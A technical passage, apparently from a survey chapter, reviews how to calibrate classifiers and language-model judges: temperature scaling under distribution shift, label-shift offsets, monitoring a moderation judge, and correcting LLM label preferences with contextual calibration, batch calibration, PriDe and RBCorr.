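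Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove a general version of this. They consider networks that fit every training example with high confidence and whose logits change little close to those examples. Many of the $k$ classes share at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of their inputs with a few others. Even for the ideal temperature, chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities, the average KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities is at least a constant times

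$$\left(1 - \alpha - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)\log k$$

With many classes, this error grows as fast as the error of a model that gives every class the same probability. A form of Mixup, which trains the network on blended examples with correspondingly blended labels, can provably keep the error bounded under some further conditions, but it requires retraining the network. Large language models generally don't fit all their pretraining text this closely, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

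The experiments are weaker evidence than the proof. In one experiment, two classes overlapped almost completely, and the log loss after temperature scaling was 4.30. A very high temperature would have given both classes about 50% and reduced the loss to about 0.693, so the temperature used was far from the best one. The result therefore makes temperature scaling look worse than it has to be.

When people disagree about a label, we have to decide what the model should be calibrated to. Suppose 60 of 100 people consider a message harmful, but the calibration data record only the majority view. A model that assigns many such messages a 60% probability of being harmful will look underconfident, because they are all labelled "harmful", and fitting a temperature will push its forecasts towards 100%.

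*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compares temperatures fitted to single labels with temperatures fitted to the full spread of human answers. The data were images with about 51 human labels each and sentence pairs for which 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. The temperature fitted to the human answers was higher in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by a factor of about 1.3 for images and 2.2 to 3.5 for sentence pairs. Using the single-label temperature instead worsened the Brier score by 0.003 on average for images and 0.079 for sentence pairs.

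Disagreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different examples, one by log loss and the other by Brier score, and the sentence pairs came from a collection of unusually ambiguous cases. The language models were also small, with at most 340 million parameters. The basic problem remains, but an easy partial remedy is to label each item with the answer of one randomly chosen person instead of the majority, which makes the expected log loss lowest at the human proportions. These labels are noisier, but fitting a single temperature doesn't require many of them.

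### Varying the temperature or retraining the model

*Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) gives each input its own temperature. A fixed temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of right and wrong answers alike. The method adds a small network that reads the image classifier's internal features, measures how typical the input is of each class, and predicts a temperature from those measurements. Log loss is lower when the temperature is low for right answers and high for wrong ones, so the network learns to assign high temperatures to inputs that resemble past mistakes.

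When each input gets its own temperature, two messages with log-odds of 2.197 could get different forecasts, for example 90% at temperature 1 and 61% at temperature 5. A function of the log-odds alone would have to give them the same forecast. Each input keeps its top class, but the order of the inputs by confidence can change, so this method could also improve abstention. Joy and colleagues report lower ECE than with a fixed temperature on image datasets, for both ordinary and shifted test images.

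The small network takes under a minute to train on most of the datasets tested, but it needs the classifier's internal features and a held-out set with enough examples that the classifier gets wrong. According to the paper, training it together with the classifier would fail because the classifier eventually gets nearly all its training examples right, so the small network would learn to predict low temperatures everywhere.

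Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, retrain the language model itself. Their method is bilevel: it solves one optimization problem inside another. The inner problem is to adjust the model's weights to predict the training answers well, given a scale and an offset for each token. The outer problem is to choose those scales and offsets so that the model is as uncertain as possible in its predictions on held-out inputs. The outer problem needs no labels, but it relies on the assumption that the model is overconfident to begin with.

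They tested four models on multiple-choice questions. The fitting data were also multiple-choice questions in the same-domain test, but the bilevel method trained on general instructions in the new-domain test. The table gives ECE, and its last column gives the bilevel method's effect on new-domain accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Same domain: temperature | Same domain: bilevel | New domain: no correction | New domain: temperature | New domain: bilevel | Accuracy change |
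|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.022 | 0.175 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | −2.35 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | +0.25 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.059 | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | −0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.056 | 0.253 | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | −8.20 |

The plain temperature did better than the bilevel method for every model within the same domain. In the new domain, the bilevel method did better for three of the four models, but its best result, for Mistral-7B, came with a large loss of accuracy. The Llama and Mistral results also varied a lot between training runs. For anyone who can label a few hundred examples from the intended domain, a temperature is worth trying first, since it takes almost no effort and can't lower accuracy.

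## Testing a correction on inputs unlike those it was fitted on

In Jin and colleagues' new-domain test, a plain temperature made two of the four language models worse calibrated than no correction. A temperature assumes that the model is right as often as before at each level of confidence. An offset for new class frequencies can also fail on new data, because it assumes that the inputs within each class look the same as before.

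### When the inputs within a class change

With $p$ for the training data and $q$ for the new data, as before, and with class 1 harmful and class 0 harmless, Bayes' rule gives the exact amount to add to the log-odds that message $x$ is harmful:

$$\log\frac{q(1)/q(0)}{p(1)/p(0)} + \log\frac{q(x\mid 1)}{p(x\mid 1)} - \log\frac{q(x\mid 0)}{p(x\mid 0)}$$

The first term is the usual offset. The other two are zero under label shift. Otherwise they depend on $x$, so no single constant is the right correction for every message.

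Suppose gamers join the moderation platform, and the phrase that used to occur in 5% of harmless messages now occurs in 15%. Harmful messages still make up 2% of the total, and 45% of them still contain the phrase. The usual offset is −3.89, but the correct offset is now −4.99 for messages with the phrase and −3.78 for those without it. The usual offset gives a message containing the phrase a 15.5% probability of harm, while the true probability has dropped to 5.8%.

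The error is far larger if the company also estimates the class frequencies from unlabeled messages. The phrase classifier now flags 15.6% of messages. The confusion-matrix method still assumes a 5% false-alarm rate, so it attributes the extra flags to harmful messages and estimates that 26.5% of messages are harmful. That estimate shrinks the offset to −1.02, which gives a message with the phrase a 76% probability of being harmful.

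### Two true rates behind the same number of flags

The same thing can happen with a language-model judge. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.871 and flags 10% of cases. If its specificity is 0.968, the Rogan-Gladen formula, which corrects a flag rate for the judge's errors, gives a true rate of 8.1%. But if the good cases have changed and specificity has fallen to 0.92, the true rate is 2.5%. The table shows this for 10,000 cases.

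| | Specificity 0.968 | Specificity 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases flagged | 706 | 220 |
| Good cases flagged | 294 | 780 |
| Total flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad cases missed | 105 | 33 |
| True rate | 8.1% | 2.5% |

Anyone who sees only the flags sees 1,000 of them either way. The judge's full scores may not help. Let $f_{\text{bad}}$ and $f_{\text{good}}$ be the original distributions of scores for bad and good cases. Suppose that in the second situation 5.7% of good cases are of a new kind that gets the same scores as bad cases, while the other good cases score as before. The overall distribution of scores is then the same in both situations, apart from rounding:

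$$0.081 f_{\text{bad}} + 0.919 f_{\text{good}} \approx 0.025 f_{\text{bad}} + 0.975\,(0.057 f_{\text{bad}} + 0.943 f_{\text{good}})$$

A million more unlabeled scores would only make the estimate of this shared distribution more precise. If the specificity has changed, more labels from the old data would be harmful, because they would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer.

Labeling 50 randomly chosen flagged cases from the new data is enough to tell the two situations apart, because about 35 would be bad in the first and about 11 in the second. The true rate is the share of cases flagged, times the share of flags that are right, divided by the sensitivity. In the second situation that is 0.10 × 0.22 / 0.871, or 2.5%. This calculation doesn't use the specificity.

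It does use the old sensitivity, which may also have changed. Checking the sensitivity is harder, because bad cases make up only 1.2% of the unflagged cases in the first situation and 0.4% in the second. A random sample would need thousands of labels to find more than a handful. It may be easier to collect bad cases from the new setting another way, such as from user complaints, though users may complain mostly about the obvious ones.

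### Temperatures on damaged images

The moderation classifier's temperature of 3 turned a score of 90% into 67.5%, because 67.5% of messages with that score were harmful. If only 55% of such messages are harmful on a new platform, the corrected score is too high, but it is still closer to the true rate than 90% is. If 95% are harmful, the correction makes the score less accurate.

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, so on harder inputs it usually corrects too little rather than making calibration worse. A temperature below 1, however, raises confidence on those inputs when it should lower it.

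In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran what they believed was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift. They fitted temperatures on clean images and tested them on images damaged in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. The damage changed neither the labels nor the class frequencies, so an offset for a new class prior would have had nothing to correct. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on online ads, after replacing some of its input categories with random ones.

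The table gives the median ECE across the shifted datasets and the upper quartile, the value that a quarter of them exceeded. The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks.

| Data | No correction | Temperature | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
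| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Ad clicks, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

On images, the temperature helped, but it removed a smaller share of the calibration error where that error was large. The ensemble did better but took ten times the computation, although five networks gave most of the benefit. On ad clicks, the temperature made calibration worse, which a fitted temperature below 1 would explain.

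*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) cites these experiments as evidence that temperature scaling often fails under even moderate shift. That is a harsh reading of the image results, where temperature scaling cut the median error on CIFAR-10 by more than half. Temperature scaling does worse in the paper's own results.

One study used 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. It trained a simple linear classifier on top of each to label satellite and aerial images. It fitted each classifier's temperature on 400 clean images, then tested the classifiers on images with synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. At the third of five levels of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and almost all the classifiers were overconfident.

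The temperatures lowered ECE on clean images. Under that level of cloud, they raised mean ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the eight encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the seven pretrained on ordinary photographs.

Results varied widely around these averages. The change in ECE ranged from −0.066 for one encoder to +0.069 for another, and ECE got worse for ten of the 16. The classifiers were overconfident on cloudy images, so the temperatures that did harm were probably below 1, because they were fitted to classifiers that were slightly underconfident on clean images. Average log loss improved, but the whole gain came from one encoder, Prithvi.

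The classifiers' calibration ranking on clean images also poorly predicted their ranking on cloudy ones. The rank correlation was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. The clouds were artificial and the encoders' weights stayed fixed, so real clouds or fully retrained networks might give different results.

### Temperatures on new questions

A change in accuracy alone can also cause a fitted temperature to make calibration worse. In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) used a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia and picking out a phrase. They selected its answers so that 90% were right in the fitting data and 10% in the test data. The fitted temperature of 0.47 made the system more confident and raised ECE on the test data from 0.700 to 0.805. When they reversed the two accuracies, the fitted temperature was 10, and it raised ECE on the test data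 from 0.080 to 0.639.

This test is artificial, and a temperature was the wrong kind of correction for it. Selecting answers by whether they were right creates label shift, with "right" and "wrong" as the two classes. The odds of a right answer fell from 9 to 1/9, so confidence that was calibrated at 90% accuracy needs an offset of −4.39 in its log-odds. Calculating that offset requires knowing that accuracy has fallen to 10%.

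The same temperature method did much better on real changes of dataset. Si and colleagues fitted it on questions people had typed into Google, and ECE on new questions of that kind fell from 0.271 to 0.040. On three other question sets, ECE fell from 0.410 to 0.125, from 0.254 to 0.064 and from 0.417 to 0.124, which left it 1.6 to 3.1 times as high as on the new Google questions.

More elaborate corrections can be less reliable on new kinds of data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests two versions of a method for calibrating language models that reason before they answer. The version built on token probabilities had a low ECE on data like its calibration data, but it did worse than the raw token probabilities when the calibration and test data came from different sets of math problems. The other version, which learns its first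 stage from data, did better on data unlike its calibration data. When the calibration and test languages differed, its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the raw probabilities.

### Corrections designed for changing inputs

One remedy is to fit the correction on several domains, such as different hospitals or platforms. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) fit a separate temperature on each domain, then train a linear regression to predict the temperature from the network's internal features. The regression gives each new input its own temperature without needing a domain label.

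One test of the multi-domain method used microscope images of cells, where each batch of experiments is a domain. The method was fitted on four batches and tested on 14 others. For one network, expected calibration error (ECE) on the new batches was 0.262 without a correction, 0.138 with a single temperature and 0.053 with the multi-domain method. The gains were much smaller on photographs of landmarks, where the three figures were 0.114, 0.108 and 0.098. On a minority of the new domains, the method did slightly worse than a single temperature.

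The method assumes that a new domain resembles a mixture of the old ones. Yu and colleagues prove a bound that makes this precise. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average gap between the fitted correction and the best correction for a domain. Then, with high probability,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} \le \sum_k \alpha_k\,\hat\varepsilon_k + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda + \text{sampling error}$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ define the mixture of old domains that best matches the new one, and $\hat\varepsilon_k$ is the measured gap on old domain $k$. The distance $d$ measures how different the new inputs are from that mixture, and $\lambda$ is the smallest total gap that any single correction could achieve on the mixture and the new domain together. Fitting the correction well on every old domain makes the first term small, but $d$ stays large if the new domain is unlike all of them.

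Another approach uses unlabeled inputs from the new domain. If the right answer for each input stays the same, then the loss on the new data is a weighted average over the old data:

$$E_q[\text{loss}] = E_p[w(x)\,\text{loss}], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The CPCS and TransCal methods estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then fit a temperature on the weighted old examples. Both methods assume covariate shift. They also assume that every kind of new input occurs in the old data, because weighting can't make up for missing examples.

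Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, propose creating the shift artificially. They pixelate the labeled calibration images at five intensities and fit a separate temperature to each of the six resulting sets, counting the clean originals. Their method SAC measures the model's average confidence on unlabeled images from the new domain and uses the temperature of the set with the closest average. 100 new images were enough. A simpler version, STS, fits one temperature to all six sets together and needs no new images.

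The table compares the ECE of a network trained on photographs and tested on black-and-white sketches with the average ECE of networks tested on Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in four visual styles. The Office-Home networks had already trained on unlabeled images in the new style.

| Method | Sketches | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.223 | 0.140 |
| One temperature | 0.161 | 0.139 |
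| CPCS | 0.388 | 0.139 |
| TransCal | 0.522 | 0.113 |
| SAC | 0.107 | 0.143 |
| STS | 0.159 | 0.125 |

The weighting methods did badly on sketches, which hardly overlap with photographs. On Office-Home, where training had brought the styles closer together, TransCal had the best average, and SAC did slightly worse than no correction.

SAC assumes that two datasets with the same average confidence need the same temperature. This assumption fails if the model stays confident while its accuracy drops sharply, much as the judge's flag rate stayed at 10%. Lehmann and colleagues found that for the encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images, confidence hardly depended on how far the damage had moved an image's internal representation. For such a model, SAC could easily produce a temperature meant for clean images.

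### A procedure for testing and monitoring a correction

A random split into fitting and test data can't reveal these failures, because both sets contain the same mix of inputs. The moderation company should hold out whole domains, such as a language, a topic or the most recent month. It should choose the domains before looking at any results, and set at least one aside for a final test after all the choices are made. It can then fit the correction on all but one of the remaining domains, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each of them.

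The company should report results separately for each domain, because overconfidence in one can cancel out underconfidence in another when the domains are pooled. Yu and colleagues found this pattern with real networks. After they fitted one temperature to 76 domains of clean and damaged images, calibration looked much better on the pooled data than on individual domains. The company should also report the number of cases in each domain, since ECE is unreliable on small samples.

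Each domain also needs a comparison of corrected and uncorrected outputs on the same cases, using log loss or the Brier score as well as ECE. For an offset, the comparison should include false alarms and misses. A trivial baseline that gives every case the same confidence is also useful. When Si and colleagues gave every answer a confidence equal to the accuracy measured on the original questions, ECE on one new question set was 0.113, lower than the 0.137 they got with temperature scaling. The low ECE from temperature scaling on that set was therefore not evidence that its confidence scores could separate right answers from wrong ones.

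After deployment, the company needs fresh labels and a rule, set in advance, for what to do with them. For the judge that flags 10% of cases, the old error rates predict that about 35 of 50 flagged cases will be bad. If people label 50 flagged cases a week, a reasonable rule is to stop using the corrected rate when 28 or fewer turn out to be bad. The rule would raise a false alarm about once a year, and it would almost certainly catch a fall in specificity to 0.92 in the first week. The company has to recalculate the expected number whenever the flag rate changes. A sudden change in the flag rate or in average confidence is a good reason to label more cases, but a steady rate doesn't justify stopping.

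For a temperature or an offset, the company can compare log loss with and without the correction on each month's labels. If the correction no longer helps, the company should refit it on half of the new labels and test it on the other half. If log loss in some domain is still higher with the refitted correction than without it, the company should withdraw the correction there. Withdrawing it brings back the original error, so people should review the messages themselves wherever the uncorrected scores are also too poor to act on.

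## Correcting a language model's preference among fixed answers

A language model that must answer with one of a few fixed labels is a classifier, and a preference for one label acts like a wrong class prior. This preference can be large. On one of Hu's moderation benchmarks, much of Llama-3.1-8B's overflagging came from a preference for the letter "A". Such a preference doesn't reflect any class counts, so the offset that corrects it has to be estimated from the model's own outputs.

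### Where the preference comes from

Language models can pick up a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that these examples also bias the answers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, favored labels frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training text. When the examples were three positive movie reviews followed by a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 rated nearly 90% of new reviews negative. When GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

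A language model's preference among fixed answers is often a simple offset. With one prompt, GPT-3 classified too many reviews as positive at the usual threshold of 50%, but a threshold of 68% would have made it 94% accurate. Raising the threshold that much is equivalent to subtracting 0.75 from the log-odds of "positive". The right offset depends on the prompt, though. Reversing the order of two examples in a prompt lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

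### Estimating the offset

The methods in this section all subtract a reference value $r_k$ from the log-probability of each label $k$ and choose the label with the highest result:

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_k\,\bigl[\log p(k \mid x) - r_k\bigr]$$

They differ in how they find $r_k$. Zhao and colleagues' contextual calibration replaces the input with one that has no content, such as "N/A", and treats any preference that remains as bias:

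$$r_k = \log p(k \mid \text{N/A})$$

With two example reviews in the prompt, GPT-3 gave the input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, which is log-odds of 0.48. Suppose it gives a new review a 58% probability, or log-odds of 0.32. Subtracting 0.48 leaves log-odds of −0.16, or 46%, so the answer changes to negative. A review rated 90% positive drops only to 85% and keeps its label. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities over three content-free inputs rather than using "N/A" alone.

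In 2023, Yu Fei and colleagues proposed domain-context calibration, which replaces "N/A", an input that doesn't look much like a real one, with random words from the task's own texts. As Reif and Schwartz (2024) describe it in *Beyond Performance*, the method builds 20 strings of random words, each with as many words as an average input, and averages the model's probabilities across them.

$$r_k = \log \frac{1}{20}\sum_{t=1}^{20} p(k \mid \text{random words}_t)$$

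Both methods can go wrong when the input has two parts. If the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, then putting "N/A" in both places produces a perfect match, and the model leans towards yes for that reason. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, therefore average over $M$ real test inputs:

$$r_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p(k \mid x_i)$$

Multiple-choice questions allow another approach, because one can move the answers around. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, introduced a method called PriDe that does this. As *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes it, PriDe assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of a preference for that letter and a score for the answer printed beside it. In logarithms, the two add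 up:

$$\log p(\text{letter } i) = a_i + s_{\text{answer beside } i} + \text{constant}$$

PriDe rotates the answers so that each appears beside every letter once, then averages each letter's log-probability over the rotations. Since every letter is paired with the same answers, any difference between the averages comes from the preferences $a_i$.

Suppose a model favors the letter A over B by 0.8 in log-odds, and favors the right answer by 0.5. If the right answer is B, the log-odds of A are 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the model wrongly chooses A. If the answers are swapped so that A is right, the log-odds of A are 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The average of 0.3 and 1.3 is 0.8, the preference for the letter. Subtracting this from 0.3 gives −0.5, so the model correctly chooses B in the original order.

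PriDe rotates the answers for only a small share of the questions and uses the average preference to correct the rest. With four choices, rotating the answers for 5% of the questions adds 15% to the computation. The method can't correct a preference that changes from question to question.

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, return to labeled data. Their method uses each answer's average log-probability as $r_k$, taken over about 100 questions in which each answer is correct equally often. They liken this to Saerens and colleagues' prior correction. Unlike subtracting an effective prior, it averages log-probabilities rather than probabilities, so a few very confident answers can strongly affect the offset.

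| Method | Source of the reference value | Labels needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Inputs without content | None | About 3 runs per prompt |
| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the task | None | 20 runs per prompt |
| Batch calibration | Test inputs | None | None |
| PriDe | Questions with rotated answers | None | 3 runs per rotated question with four choices |
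| RBCorr | Questions balanced by right answer | About 100 | None beyond scoring those questions |

### Results before 2025

With no examples in the prompt, contextual calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% on news topics and from 22.0% to 59.7% on the texts with 14 topics.

Two years later, Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 13 tasks with Google's PaLM 2 models. The smaller model's accuracy averaged 66.2% without correction, 62.4% with contextual calibration, 65.0% with domain-context calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration. On question-and-sentence pairs, contextual calibration lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 56.9%. Batch calibration also did best on average with the larger model, but it lowered that model's accuracy by about three points on each of two paraphrase datasets. Multiplying the offset by a factor fitted to labeled examples added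 one more point to the smaller model's average.

Reif and Schwartz ran a much broader test, with ten models and 279 tasks. Contextual calibration improved accuracy little or not at all, and it made instruction-tuned models more biased. Domain-context calibration helped when the prompt contained few or no examples, but it mostly failed for instruction-tuned models when the prompt contained eight or more. On the small models where they tried it, light retraining on 16 labeled examples improved performance far more than either method.

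PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers. Llama-2-70B's top answer had an average probability of 0.35 on the questions where PriDe changed it, compared with 0.61 on all questions. A modest offset should have this effect because it can only reverse close decisions.

### Whether an offset carries over

Bhatt and Ivanova tested RBCorr on 12 open-weight models. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning, and the change in percentage points from each correction.

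| Questions | Choices | No correction | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2 | 74.2 | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 2 | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 3 | 49.0 | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | 3 | 49.2 | +8.7 | +8.8 | +9.9 |
| Humanities exams | 4 | 52.5 | −10.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Science exams | 4 | 52.1 | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

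On reading comprehension, 41% of the model's answers would have had to change to give equal numbers of yes and no. RBCorr reduced that to about 1%. The model was less biased on the exam questions, so there was little to gain from correcting it. The instruction-tuned version was also less biased on most of the tests, and its largest gain from RBCorr was 5.8 points.

Bhatt and Ivanova compared RBCorr and PriDe on exam questions using four Llama-2 models. The two methods worked about equally well for three of the models. For the fourth, the 7B chat model, PriDe raised accuracy by 9.6% of its starting value and RBCorr by 2.5%. The choice between them therefore depends mainly on whether labels or computation is easier to get.

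An offset fitted in one setting rarely worked in another. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction that a newly fitted offset achieved. Offsets passed in 21.9% of transfers between datasets, 10.4% between models of the same family, and 10.4% between prompts. This test is strict, especially where the gain was small, but on average across all transfers between models, accuracy also hardly changed and bias increased slightly. Anyone who edits the prompt or upgrades the model should therefore refit the offset.

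### Labels of several tokens

Most of these methods use the probability of a single token, but many labels have several tokens. The first token alone can't distinguish "very positive" from "very negative". Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a label distinguishes them but penalizes long labels, because each probability is below one.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, correct for length first and then for the model's preference. For a label $y$ of $n$ tokens, they take the geometric mean of the token probabilities and divide it by the same quantity for content-free inputs:

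$$\text{score}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{1/n}}{p(y \mid \text{no content})^{1/n}}$$

Their example of an enthusiastic product review shows why both steps matter. Llama-3.1-8B had to choose among five sentiment labels and a deliberately absurd sixth, the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. The table gives the probabilities of the three relevant labels.

| Label | Product of probabilities | Geometric mean | Contextual calibration of the product | Both steps |
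|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive (correct) | 13% | 20% | Almost 0 | 81% |
| Positive | 86% | 39% | Almost 0 | 14% |
| Dickens | Almost 0 | 41% | 99% | 4% |

The geometric mean favors Dickens because the passage is so famous that the model can predict most of the remaining words once it has begun. Applying contextual calibration to the product favors Dickens even more, because it divides by the passage's tiny probability after a content-free input.

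The same problem made contextual calibration do badly on real labels. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense measured the class-averaged F1 score, which combines the share of a class's members that the model identifies with the share of its guesses for that class that are right. Across eight datasets, Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.2 with uncorrected products, 15.4 with contextual calibration of the products, and 63.5 with both contextual calibration and the length correction. Batch calibration with the length correction scored slightly higher, at 65.9.

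The two-step method lowered F1 from 83.8 to 78.0 on news topics and from 42.3 to 38.2 on movie reviews. Those datasets have only four and five labels, so the five examples in the prompt could show the model every label. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that the correction was unnecessary there.

### When every input gets the same label

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, October 2026) examines the extreme case, in which a model gives nearly every input the same label. Accuracy on a balanced two-label test doesn't reveal this collapse, because a model that always answers "circle" scores 50%, the same as one that guesses at random.

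The experiments used five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Llama-3 and Qwen3.5 generate text from left to right. LLaDA, its chat-tuned version and iLLaDA are diffusion language models, which start with masked positions and fill them in over several steps, remasking the least certain tokens along the way. In the main tests, each prompt contained 4 to 30 examples, split as evenly as possible between the two labels, followed by one of 200 queries.

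The labels came from 20 pairs of words. In ten of these pairs, Guo and Yuan changed only the words, so movie reviews labeled "positive" and "negative" in one test were labeled "fast" and "slow" in another. The choice of words strongly affected the models' answers. With "circle" and "square", the models answered "circle" more than 80% of the time in 170 of 172 conditions. With "strong" and "weak", none of the five collapsed.

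The order of the examples mattered for some pairs. With "ancient" and "modern", three models collapsed to "ancient" when the labels alternated, but all five collapsed to "modern" when examples with the same label were grouped together. In 33 of the 45 combinations of model and word pair that collapsed, the model had favored the same word before seeing any examples.

Guo and Yuan then corrected the log-odds from a single pass through the model, in 86 conditions with eight examples each. The model had collapsed in 45 of them, including 19 with left-to-right models. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of the 45 and spoiled two of the 41 healthy conditions. Domain-context calibration also repaired 16. When the reference was the same query without examples, the correction repaired only four.

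Contextual calibration fails when a content-free input shows too little of the bias. If the log-odds average 6 on real queries but only 3 on "N/A", subtracting 3 leaves an average of 3, and the model may still give every query the same label. Guo and Yuan compared these two values in the 38 most severe conditions. Contextual calibration repaired none of the 18 conditions in which "N/A" showed less than 55% of the bias, but it repaired four of the five in which "N/A" showed at least 80%.

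Batch calibration restored a reasonable balance between the two labels in all 45 collapsed conditions, but restored accuracy in only 36. Balance alone is weak evidence of a repair, because subtracting the average from log-odds that are pure noise also usually leaves some inputs on each side of zero. After centering, Model B, the badly ordered example from earlier, refused four of the eight requests instead of all of them, but still got only four decisions right.

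The nine conditions in which accuracy didn't recover were like Model B. After Guo and Yuan removed the average, the remaining differences in log-odds carried no information about the right label. This is an ordering error, which no offset can fix. In eight of the nine, every method they tried failed. Contextual calibration worked in the ninth, Llama-3 with "ancient" and "modern", but results for that word pair varied between versions of the experiment.

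The pattern held in further tests. With three new pairs of label words, each pair matched in number of tokens, batch calibration rebalanced all 298 collapsed conditions and restored accuracy in 207 of them. With four labels instead of two, batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapsed conditions, while contextual calibration repaired only 49.

Calibration doesn't always balance a model's answers. *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) tested two models on finding faults in computer logs, where half the cases had faults. In 11 of 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the model flagged fewer than 15% or more than 85% of cases. Contextual calibration reduced the number of these extreme combinations to 10, and batch calibration raised it to 12. This may be because a few extreme log-odds can distort an average. If 19 cases have log-odds of 1 and one has −19, the average is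 zero, and subtracting it still leaves 95% of the cases flagged. Subtracting the median avoids this. When each prompt included three similar past cases with their labels, none of the eight combinations using such prompts was extreme, even without a correction.

### Correcting a diffusion model while it writes

All these repairs applied to log-odds from a single pass. A diffusion model takes several passes to write an answer, so Guo and Yuan also added the contextual-calibration offset to the logits of the two label words before each masking step. They tried this in 96 conditions with the three diffusion models, not all of which had collapsed, and counted four repairs.

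The correction brought only two of the four cases close to balance. LLaDA's share of "positive" answers fell from 89% to 51%, and that of its chat-tuned version fell from 90% to 50%. In the third case, iLLaDA's share of "easy" answers fell only from 96% to 77%. In the fourth, its share of "safe" answers rose from zero to 26% with 12 examples in the prompt, but fell back to 5% with 30. The correction made some other results worse. In one condition, it lowered LLaDA's share of "safe" answers from a reasonable 60% to 23%. In another, the share of LLaDA's answers that were neither label rose from 1% to 23%.

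The contrast with batch calibration's 45 out of 45 is partly due to the method used inside the loop, contextual calibration. Even in a single pass, that method had repaired only six of the diffusion models' 26 collapsed conditions, compared with ten of 19 for the left-to-right models. But the later steps can also cause a collapse themselves. With "true" and "false" in alternating order, the chat-tuned LLaDA's single-pass answers were 65% to 94% accurate, while its finished answers were "true" 69% to 99% of the time.

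An ordinary left-to-right model has no such loop, so it chooses a one-token label once, from one set of logits. If it always takes the most probable label, adding an offset to those logits gives the same answer as correcting the single-pass log-odds. The figure of four in 96 is therefore not evidence against correcting one-token answers from ordinary models.

### When the test batch really is unbalanced

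Batch calibration treats any lean in the average as bias, so it makes decisions worse when the lean is correct. Suppose the moderation company uses a language model that has no preference between its two labels. Its log-odds average +2 for harmful messages and −2 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. At a threshold of zero, it misclassifies 2.3% of each class.

On a platform where 2% of messages are harmful, the batch average is 0.02 × 2 − 0.98 × 2 = −1.92. Subtracting it moves the threshold down to −1.92, and the model then flags 47% of harmless messages. Among 10,000 messages, false alarms rise from about 220 to about 4,600, and the company catches about five more harmful messages.

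In general, if a share $\pi$ of the batch is harmful and the log-odds average $\mu_1$ for harmful messages and $\mu_0$ for harmless ones, the batch average differs from the midpoint between the two classes by

$$\left(\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The error grows with both the imbalance and the distance between the classes, so a model that separates them widely gets a larger unwanted offset.

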